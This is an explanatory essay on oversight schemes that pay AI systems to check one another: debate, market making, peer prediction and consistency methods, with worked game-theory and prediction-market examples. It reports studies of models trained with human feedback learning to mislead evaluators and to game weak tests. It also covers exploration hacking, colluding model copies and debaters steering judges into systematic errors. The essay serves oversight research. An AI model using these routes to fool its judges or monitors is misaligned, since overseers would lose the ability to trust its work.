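# Hidden Assumptions in Incentive-Based AI Oversight: Debate, Market Making, Peer Prediction and Consistency

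## Paying AI systems to check one another: the idea and its assumptions

Incentive-based oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. A developer sets rules that should give honest answers the highest scores, then trains or selects systems on those scores. The principle comes from economics. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them, so the auctioneer learns each bidder's valuation without having to trust anyone.

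The methods belong to a wider research area called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

### Why direct feedback fails on hard work

Developers usually steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the main model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. The developer wants correct work, but training rewards predicted approval. The two mostly coincide on easy tasks but diverge on hard ones, where a model can get more reward for work that looks correct than for work that is correct.

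*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how far human approval diverges from correctness. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and had people judge the outputs under time limits of three and ten minutes. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and by 14 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers about the passages before training and 65% afterwards (47% and 70% with a different reward model). The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest benchmark tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write programs that were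 harder to read and partly incorrect but still passed every test the evaluators devised.

Those results came from small models and hurried judges, but later results are similar. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but on a marketplace benchmark it also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common. Using expert judges only partly solves the problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted by hand, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. No training process had selected those errors for getting past experts.

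In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry mainly that when training rewards approval, the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. They consider tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's safety. Hiring more reviewers for these tasks averages out their random mistakes but not the mistakes they share.

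### What the payoff replaces

Instead of asking people to grade an answer, developers can have other AI systems, or the same system on another occasion, check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models produced outputs that were harder to criticise but also became better critics, which gives some reason to think that AI systems will be able to do this checking. The developer then has to set a payoff that makes honest checking worthwhile, and there are four main families of proposals for doing so.

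In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge (a person or a weaker model), and the model the judge sides with earns the reward. Its proponents expect a lie to be harder to defend than to expose. In market making, one model predicts where a judge's opinion will end up, and another earns a reward for arguments that change the prediction. When no further argument changes it, the prediction becomes the answer.

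Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what other participants answered. Nobody has to know the truth to do the scoring, but the method assumes that honest and informative answers are the best guide to other answers. Consistency methods score a model's answers against its own other answers, for instance to a rephrased question. They are meant to expose errors and lies as contradictions, although Bowman and colleagues warn that accepting only consistent answers may not always work.

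Paying AI systems to check one another is still mostly at the research stage. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), scalable oversight has made progress in limited scenarios, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Payoffs and equilibria

A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. Suppose that two models review the same technical report, and that the developer, who cannot check the report, pays them for agreeing. Each can do the work and state what it finds, or return a stock answer ("no serious problems") without looking. Agreement on specific findings pays more than agreement on the stock answer, because it seldom comes about by chance. The average payoffs might look like this, with model A's first in each cell:

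| | B reviews honestly | B gives stock answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews honestly** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A gives stock answer** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both models review honestly, neither gains by switching alone, because its payoff would drop from 2 to 0. A set of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, and one in which everyone is honest is an honest equilibrium. Unfortunately, the stock answers are also an equilibrium. If one model starts to review honestly while its partner does not, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Both would earn more if they switched together, but neither gains by switching alone.

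A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other participants do. Honesty is not dominant here, because the best reply depends on what the partner does. The developer could make honesty dominant by paying more than 1 for an honest review even when the partner returns the stock answer, but the developer cannot directly recognise an honest review.

The order of play also matters. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other gives the best reply to that commitment. If A moves first in the table, it does best to commit to an honest review, and B's best reply is to do the same, which rules out the bad equilibrium. But this depends on the amounts: if the 2s and the 1s were swapped, joint honesty would still be a Nash equilibrium, but A would do best to commit to the stock answer.

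Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best strategy, but the term covers guarantees of different strength. In the strong version, honesty is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. In the weak version, honesty is best provided that everyone else is honest, a condition that the table above meets even with its stock answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) introduces incentive compatibility as truth-telling being optimal for all participants, then proves the weak version for its peer prediction scheme. It also proves that no other equilibrium pays any participant more, which gives participants a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium but does not show how they would get out of a worse one.

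### Scoring rules that reward candour

The simplest case has one forecaster and no opponent. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster cannot raise her expected score by reporting something other than her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report lowers it.

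The logarithmic score, which they trace back at least to I. J. Good's work in 1952, is strictly proper. It pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Scores are therefore zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Take someone who believes that an event has a probability of 0.8:

- Reporting 0.8 earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The expected score is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61), or about −0.50.
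- Reporting 0.9 earns −0.11 or −2.30, and the expected score is about −0.54.
- Reporting 0.7 gives about −0.53, and reporting 0.99 gives about −0.93.

Exaggerating raises the forecaster's score a little when she is right and lowers it a lot when she is wrong. The same holds for any belief *p*. The expected score from reporting *r* is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), and its slope, *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), is zero only where *r* = *p*.

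Some sensible-looking payments lack this property. For example, if the score is the probability given to the actual outcome, someone who believes an outcome has probability 0.8 expects 0.68 from reporting 0.8 and 0.80 from claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues knowingly used an improper rule with their programming evaluators to discourage noncommittal answers. A verdict given with full confidence earned \$9 if correct and \$1 if wrong, a verdict given with 75% confidence earned \$4 or \$2, and answering "unsure" earned \$2. An evaluator who was 60% sure could therefore expect \$5.80 from claiming certainty and \$3.20 from claiming 75%. Because of this, the researchers warned against reading the stated confidences as probabilities.

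A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of whatever determines the score, which in AI oversight may be a judge's approval rather than the truth. If a judge approves 65% of wrong answers of some type, a model scored on predicting the verdict on such an answer maximizes its expected score by honestly forecasting a 0.65 chance of approval, even if it represents the answer as certainly wrong.

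### Five questions for any scheme

Paying AI systems to check one another requires some way to settle who earns what. A weather forecast is settled by the weather itself, which forecasters cannot influence. Debate and market making depend on a judge's verdict, peer prediction on other participants' answers, and consistency methods on the model's own other answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols for breaking a hard task into smaller ones assume that a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, although experts may well disagree about some pieces. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly treats human oversight in general as another verification stage whose reliability has to be established.

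The motive assumption is that participants act to maximise their payoffs and have no stronger outside aim. This is true by definition in game theory, where payoffs represent what the players want. With an AI model, the developer sets the payoffs, and the model may or may not act to maximise them. Even a weak competing aim can be enough to distort a report. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8 lowers the expected score of the forecaster in the example by about 0.04, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating whenever the outside benefit is worth more than that.

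Paying AI systems to check one another assumes there is enough reward and search effort to bring out corrections. Even a participant that cares only about the payoff may not find a correction worth the trouble. In a market, liquidity is the amount of money it takes to move the price. Its counterpart in an AI scheme is the reward and search effort available for finding and stating a correction. Near the best report, the logarithmic score is almost flat, so correcting a probability from 0.82 to 0.80, when 0.80 is right, raises the expected score by only about 0.001. If finding the correction takes a long computation that lowers the model's payoff by more than this gain, the error stays.

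*Are the participants independent?* Independence is both statistical (participants do not share errors) and strategic (they do not coordinate). Both are doubtful for AI systems, since a developer may well use several copies of one model. Two copies can give the same stock answer without coordinating. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten AI-written papers that each suggest a new model is safe. The papers are reassuring if treated as separate pieces of evidence, but if all ten rest on one mistaken theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper would.

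*Does training reach the equilibrium?* A proof that honesty is an equilibrium does not show that training will reach it. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* lists the standard assumptions behind predicting that players will reach a given equilibrium, including that the players are rational and that the structure of the game is common knowledge. Training replaces the players' reasoning by adjusting a model's weights towards whatever earned reward. The convergence assumption is that this process ends at the strategies the theory calls optimal. Training could instead stall at a worse equilibrium, or the model could avoid certain strategies during training so that they are never rewarded and reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking. Convergence alone also does not guarantee a good outcome. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, training did raise human approval, but the problem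 was how rewards were settled.

### How an assumption becomes hidden

A guarantee can acceptably have conditions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers one for a person who questions a single model over several rounds. The guarantee is stated in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each application must supply these two rates, so anyone who wants to rely on the result knows what to measure. An assumption is hidden when a reader of the conclusion would not know that anything needed to be measured.

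Sometimes an experiment does not meet the conditions of the theorem behind it. The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues assumes that all participants and experts (the models that do the predicting) share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. They call this assumption unrealistic and prove a second theorem, which instead assumes a large pool of participants and experts whose priors are drawn independently from one population. Their training experiment, however, used only four participants, all copies of a single model. The experiment may still be good evidence that the method works, but the second theorem does not explain why.

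In the theorems, the experts receive a payoff for accurate probabilities, so their honesty is part of what the theorems establish. The training experiment had to assume honesty, because its expert was a small model without fine-tuning and no payoff shaped its behaviour. Qiu and colleagues assume honest experts in the caption to their diagram of the method, but write in the main text that experts need not be honest.

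In other cases the result depends on a feature of the experiment that the summary leaves out. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, found that the evidence for debate improving judges' accuracy came from experiments in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked, typically a passage that only they could read. As of 2025 the benefit had not carried over to experiments where the debaters had little or no extra information. "Debate helps judges" fairly describes the first kind of experiment, but the hard case for oversight is one where the judge can read everything and still cannot follow it.

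The market analogy brings in further assumptions, which are perhaps the easiest to miss because they can go unstated. Traders in a prediction market choose which questions to bet on, risk their own money, and are paid when a public event proves them right. A model in training doesn't choose its questions and has no money to lose, and its reward often depends only on another model's opinion.

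## Prediction markets: what has to hold for a price to be informative

The basic instrument of a prediction market is the binary contract, which pays \$1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the event a probability of 0.8 expects to gain by buying below 80 cents and by selling above it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so observers usually read the price as the traders' joint estimate of the probability.

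Such prices have a good record. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money exchanges, with models built on opinion polls. In the US presidential race, every market-based forecaster was more accurate than every poll-based model, and Kalshi also beat all of those models in the state and Senate races. But a national race is only one event, and states tend to swing together, so these results amount to fewer independent tests than the number of contests suggests. Kalshi did less well on the House of Representatives. A trader who bet against its prices every day, using FiveThirtyEight's forecast of which party would control the House, would have made 32 cents per dollar staked. In individual House districts, where Kalshi ran markets for only six days, trading was thin and accuracy suffered.

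### Hanson's market maker

On an ordinary exchange, a buyer has to find a seller. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, removes that need with an automated trader that always quotes a price. His logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) applies the logarithmic score to a sequence of reports. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one if they pay the previous person's score and collect their own. The intermediate payments cancel, so the sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last reports, however many people trade in between.

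The same rule can run as a shop that sells contracts. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome *i* that traders hold. The market maker keeps a running total called the cost function:

C(*q*) = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

A trader who changes the holdings from *q* to *q*′ pays C(*q*′) − C(*q*). The price of outcome *i* is the slope of C with respect to *q*ᵢ, exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*), and the prices add up to 1. The sponsor chooses *b*. If all *n* outcomes start at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*.

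If *b* = 100 and no contracts have been sold on either of two outcomes, the price starts at 0.5. To raise it to 0.8, a trader needs exp(*q*/100) = 4, so she buys 100 ln 4, or about 139 contracts. They cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2, or about \$92. If the event happens, she collects \$139, a profit of \$47. Otherwise she loses the \$92. If she believes the probability is 0.8, her expected profit is 0.8 × 47 − 0.2 × 92, or about \$19. Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, stopping at any other price would lower her expected profit. The sponsor can lose at most 100 ln 2, or about \$69.

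*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) gives the general formula for a trader's expected profit. A trader who moves the probabilities from *r* to her own belief *p* expects to earn *b* × Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ). The sum is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much information separates two probability distributions, and here it measures the information she has added to the price. In the example it is 0.193, and she expects to earn 100 times that, or 19.3.

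### Why anyone trades, and who pays for research

The subsidy gives traders a reason to trade when they might otherwise refuse. Suppose there is no market maker, and Ann offers to buy a contract from Ben at 60 cents. Ben thinks the event has a probability of 0.5, so selling looks profitable. But Ann can only gain what Ben loses, so her offer is a sign that she knows something, and Ben should revise his estimate before he answers. Ann should be just as suspicious if he accepts. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, prove that this reasoning can stop trade altogether. If rational, risk-averse traders have already made every exchange that benefits them all, and then receive private information, they can never agree to a further trade, however much each has learned.

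Prices can still move under Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade result. They also show that there is always an equilibrium in which price changes reveal everything the traders know. But nobody makes money from information in that equilibrium, so it works only if the traders got their information for free.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz stated this difficulty as a paradox in 1980. If a price already reflected everything that research could uncover, no one would pay for the research, and then the price could not reflect its findings. When information is costly, prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough for the traders who correct them to recover the cost of their research.

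Someone therefore has to lose money to the informed traders. On commercial exchanges, the public bears most of these losses. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) cites several recent studies of Polymarket and Kalshi in which a small group of sophisticated traders takes most of the gains, funded by retail traders' losses. Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor bears the loss, and *b* determines how much research the sponsor pays for.

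Suppose the trader in the example starts with a probability estimate of 0.5, the same as the price, and can do research that is equally likely to move her estimate to 0.8 or 0.2. Her expected profit from trading on either result is \$19. If the research costs \$20, she won't do it, and the price will stay at 0.5. If it costs \$1,000, the sponsor has to raise *b* to about 5,200 to make it worthwhile, and accept a possible loss of about \$3,600. Competition weakens the incentive further, because only the first person to trade on a finding profits from it. If two traders can each do the research for \$12 and are equally likely to trade first, each expects to earn less than \$10 from trading if both do it, which doesn't cover the cost.

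The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* concludes that the subsidy parameter *b* should measure how important a question is, and that a sponsor might lower *b* once key information becomes public.

The drawback of raising *b* is that moving the price takes more money. A trader with \$20 to spend can push it from 0.5 to 0.59 when *b* is 100, but only to 0.502 when *b* is 5,200. A large subsidy therefore attracts costly research but reduces the influence of informed traders who have little money. A developer who rewards AI models for finding errors also needs a reward large enough to attract costly research, and has in effect chosen a value of *b* even if no one has calculated it.

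### An event that traders cannot cheaply change

All of these calculations assume that traders can't influence the event. That assumption fails for Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched on February 12, 2026. The contract pays \$1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The outcome is public and nobody disputes it, but anyone who holds the contract can try to influence it by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last few seconds.

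Dai and colleagues found that some of them did this. After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds before each close. The jump was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was near even odds, when a small push is most likely to decide the result. Prices then partly reversed within ten seconds, which news would not have caused.

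The researchers classed about 1,600 windows as manipulated because their closing order flow was unusual enough. A side priced at 90% or more just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time in manipulated windows when the closing order flow went against it. In the manipulated windows, 821 of some 243,000 wallets gained \$8.2 million, and retail traders lost \$7.6 million. The researchers picked out those wallets by their profits, so the total alone doesn't prove intent, but the same wallets only broke even the rest of the time.

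In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon fixed at the average over the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The burst of orders largely disappeared, and the pushes that remained no longer decided outcomes. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspect wallets made \$7.4 million in manipulated windows, and over an equally long period afterwards they made \$8,000. Some of that fall was to be expected, because the researchers had selected the wallets for their earlier gains, so the change in order flow is better evidence that the new rule worked.

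Traders can also influence an outcome by voting on it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, whose votes settle the market and who may also trade in it. If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice predicts his vote and the price reflects the expected outcome. If he is likely enough to trade, she sets a price that lets the two of them split a profit, and the price is no longer a forecast. In one worked example, which uses a different proper scoring rule, Alice switches to collusion once Bob has only about a 5% chance of trading.

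The bets must therefore be settled by a public event that would cost traders more to influence than they could win by influencing it. This is hard to satisfy in AI schemes that have no outside event to settle them, above all market making, which rewards participants for persuading the judge.

### When honest trading pays

Under the logarithmic rule, someone who trades only once does best by being honest, but someone who can trade again may prefer to mislead the other traders and then profit from their mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that whether misleading them is worthwhile depends on how the traders' information is related.

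They illustrate bluffing with two coins. Alice and Bob each see one coin, and the contract pays if both show heads. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. With fair coins the price starts at 0.25, and *b* is again 100. Suppose Alice sees tails, so that she knows the contract is worthless:

- If she is honest, she pushes the price to zero and earns \$29.
- If she bluffs, she raises the price to 0.5, as she would with heads, which costs her \$41. When Bob has tails he pushes the price to zero and she gets nothing more. When he has heads he raises the price to 0.75, and she then pushes it to zero and collects \$139. Bob has heads half of the time, so the bluff also earns \$29 on average.

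The two amounts are equal because Bob knows Alice might bluff. If he expected her to be honest, he would raise the price to 1 when he had heads, and she could bluff and make an unlimited profit from his error. Chen and colleagues allow Alice only these two opening moves, and find an equilibrium in which she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. The price after Bob's trade will therefore sometimes be 0.75 for a contract that cannot pay out.

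Their other example is much more favorable to honest trading. A factory has used either good materials, in which case 1% of its products break in the first month, or bad materials, in which case 10% do. Each trader has bought one product and knows whether it broke. Given the quality of the materials, whether one product breaks doesn't help predict whether another will, so the traders' signals are conditionally independent. In this case, Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is the only equilibrium.

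The two cases differ in how one trader's information affects the value of another's. Customers' experiences overlap because they are all evidence about the same materials, so each customer gains by trading before the others use up the profit. The coins complement each other. Knowing one is worth more to someone who already knows the other, so a trader who can choose prefers to go second. Chen and colleagues suggest making later trades pay progressively less, which limits the gain from waiting or bluffing, and prove that the price then converges to what the traders would conclude if they pooled their information.

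The analysis covers signals that are independent of each other outright, as with the coins, and signals that are independent once the quality of the materials is given, as with the products. It doesn't cover signals that are neither, and traders who share a source of error, as two copies of one AI model might, will usually have such signals.

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, asks only whether the price eventually reflects traders' pooled information, even if they act strategically along the way. He makes no assumption about independence and finds that the answer depends on the contract. For contracts he calls separable, the price converges to the value implied by the pooled information in every equilibrium as trading nears its end. Roughly, a contract is separable if, whenever its value is uncertain, at least one trader has a chance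 of learning something that changes her estimate of it. The contract on two heads is separable, so its price eventually converges to that value even if traders bluff.

This fails if the contract instead pays when the two coins match. Alice sees heads, but Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so her estimate stays at 0.5, and so does Bob's for the same reason. Neither has any reason to trade, and the price can stay at 0.5 forever, even though together they know the answer. Similarly, paying each reviewer for moving the price would not reveal an error that can be seen only by combining two facts held by different reviewers.

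Separability is also fragile, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out, because small changes in what the traders know can destroy it. They propose letting traders acquire more signals, which helps only if the signals are worth what traders pay for them.

### Traders who want to move the price

Some traders care about the price itself. A candidate may want to look like the favourite, or an employee may want a project to look on schedule. Under Hanson's rule with *b* = 100, pushing a correct price of 0.8 up to 0.9 costs \$4.40 on average, so a trader who stands to gain more than that from the higher price has a reason to push it.

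The usual reply is that whoever corrects the price can then earn the \$4.40. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulation can improve prices on average. Other traders don't know what price the manipulator is aiming for, but they allow for the average manipulation, so it has no effect. The unpredictable remainder makes informed trading more profitable, so more traders do the research. The argument depends on traders who know roughly what manipulation to expect and can afford to bet against it.

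Laboratory results have mostly supported the reply. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) ran markets in an asset that could pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders learned one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half learned the other, so together they knew its value. In some markets, the experimenters gave some traders an extra incentive to distort the price. Dai and colleagues report that the other traders anticipated the biased offers and discounted them, and that prices were as accurate as they were without the incentive. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) instead rewarded some traders for influencing outsiders whose only information was the prices. Those traders tried to move prices, but there was no evidence that the outsiders' forecasts became less accurate.

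Outsiders can also lose by distrusting prices. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acted as managers who could base decisions on market prices. When the managers suspected manipulation, they made too little use of the prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

Laboratory experiments can run only a handful of markets, usually with students who bet on abstract questions. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) instead used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users bet a play currency that they could at the time convert into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone. The results contradict the usual reply that other traders quickly correct a manipulated price.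 The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

Traders corrected prices more in busier markets. Within a week, they had undone 33% of the shock in markets with an above-median number of participants and 17% in the rest. But the effect was clear even in the busiest groups. The researchers repeated the experiment with smaller shocks on 110 markets whose currency was convertible into dollars. The gap shrank there too, perhaps faster, but was still visible on every day they measured.

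These were small markets, with 27 traders on average when the shock came, and the lasting error was only about 3 points in either direction, so traders had little to gain by correcting it. Manifold's prices are also well calibrated, in that events priced at 40% have happened about 40% of the time. Prices can evidently be well calibrated on average even when a stranger can shift them for two months.

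Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation, which is relevant beyond Manifold, is that traders learn from the price, so some of the people who should correct a false price come to believe it. In a simulation, 11 traders who kept their own beliefs reversed only about 40% of a price shock, because they had limited funds and disliked risk. When the traders adopted the market price as their belief, they reversed none of it. The field data are consistent with this. When the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, giving traders another forecast to consult, 47% of the shock disappeared within a week, compared with 23% for other questions, though the difference is of borderline statistical significance.

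Rasooly and Rozzi expect a shock of a given size to last longer in markets with millions of dollars at stake than in smaller ones, because it would cost more to undo and other traders would take such an expensive bet as a sign of real knowledge. Nobody has yet run an experiment to test this.

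## Debate before a judge

For questions that no public event will settle, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed relying on a judge's verdict on an argument between two AI systems. The simplest version of their protocol has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
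4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge would have changed sides at each step, so the debate has to continue until neither debater can change the judge's mind.

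The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a move is good, but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end. After training, the developer can skip the argument and use the opening answer, because a debater that expects a challenge does best to open with an answer that would survive one.

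Irving and colleagues' central claim is that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. The proposal rests on this claim, which they regard as empirical and which may be true in some settings and false in others. If it is true, they hope that both debaters will be honest in every equilibrium and that training can find such an equilibrium.

### What a weak judge could decide

To study how much debate might extend the range of questions a judge can answer, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one adviser can give it evidence, it can answer those in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. For example, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution.

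An opponent extends the judge's reach again. Alice proposes *x*, Bob looks for an objection *y*, and Alice wins if some *x* survives every *y*. Further rounds add further layers, so that the debate decides whether a formula of this form is true:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

Here *q* is the question, H is the judge's final check, ∃ means "for some" and ∀ means "for every". Alice picks the values marked ∃ and Bob picks those marked ∀. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula. PSPACE includes perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves, and counting an exponentially large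 collection of objects that are each easy to check.

Adding up a long list shows how little of the work the judge has to do. Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, but Alice claims the total is 50,007. The judge asks her for the totals of the two halves. Her two figures have to add up to 50,007, or she loses at once, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. The disputed part shrinks to 512 numbers, then 256, and after ten rounds to a single number. The judge looks it up and finds that Alice has misstated it.

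The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. Checking the total directly would have taken 1,023 additions. A list of about a million numbers would need twenty rounds. If Alice's total is right, she can give correct figures in every round, and whichever number Bob leads the judge to will match the list. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many primes lie below a very large number, with a judge who adds, subtracts and then tests one number for primality. They stress that these results are analogies, and that they do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

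### What the result takes for granted

The debaters do the work that the judge avoids. To say which half is wrong, Bob has to know what each half adds up to, which takes him about a thousand additions. If he identified the false half 95% of the time, he would get through all ten rounds without a mistake only about 60% of the time, and Alice's false total would stand the other 40%. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that, for harder problems, the original result assumes the honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. With less computing power, an honest debater may face a false argument whose flaw neither side can find.

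The judge also has to accept whatever nobody disputes. In the example, the judge never checks the half that Bob doesn't dispute, and accepts Alice's figure for it, assuming Bob would have objected if it were false. This is safe only if at least one debater is honest and able to spot the error, which is less likely if the two are copies of one model.

The judge has to be right about the last small claim. Random mistakes make only some verdicts wrong, but debaters can steer the dispute towards a systematic error. If the judge always misreads 7 as 1, Bob can defeat a correct total by leading the dispute to any 7 in the list.

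In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues report, the judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels, which they could not alter. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% after debate, and with four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

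The comparison is imperfect because the unaided judge chose among ten digits, while the debate judge chose between two. But the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The liar had to commit to a digit in advance. Without that rule, accuracy after debate was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, whereas the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only the pixels that made up the digit. This rule prevented an honest debater from disproving an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

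Disputes about a list can always be reduced to a number the judge can look up, but arguments about what an experiment implies, or whether a policy is wise, may never reach a claim the judge can check. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, but they note that debate becomes useless if arguing that nothing is certain always wins.

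The central claim of debate is that lies are harder to defend than to refute. This seems true of the list, where every lie eventually contradicts a printed number, but in ordinary argument a misleading claim may take one sentence to make and several paragraphs to correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some evidence for the claim, since language models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs. However, arguing against their beliefs could lead them to produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments.

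### Is honesty an equilibrium?

In the PSPACE result, the judge has limited time but perfect judgement. Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, starts with a judge who is easily misled. In his example, an AI system proposes a travel route, and the judge approves any route described as "peaceful" without checking the distance. He values debate mainly for correcting such mistakes, and only secondarily for any increase in what the judge can compute.

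Demski assumes that every misleading argument has a "defeater", an explanation that makes the judge see what is wrong with it. A misleading defeater has its own defeater, and so on. The judge scores each statement as it is made. A player earns 1 point for a convincing rebuttal, and the opponent loses 2. A player with nothing honest left to say can concede without losing more points.

The penalty for being refuted is larger than the reward for making an argument, to discourage lies that might go unanswered. Suppose a debater has run out of honest replies but can think of a convincing lie. The opponent will refute it if the debate continues, but there is a 10% chance that the debate ends first. If the lie earned 1 point and the penalty were also 1, the debater would lose that point with a probability of 0.9, for an expected gain of 0.1. With a penalty of 2, the expected value is 1 − 1.8, or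 −0.8, so the debater does better to concede. Honesty is then the best reply to an honest opponent, which makes it an equilibrium.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the same penalty discourages honest objections. A debater who exposes a lie gains 1 point but then loses 2 if the liar responds with another convincing lie, so exposing the lie is worthwhile only if the chance of such a response is below one half. Otherwise, the first debater can lie and the second will concede. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

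Shah also argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring is enough if arguments come to an end. The honest debater breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the opponent has to dispute one of them. The honest debater then breaks that claim down too, and this repeats until the judge can check the disputed claim directly.

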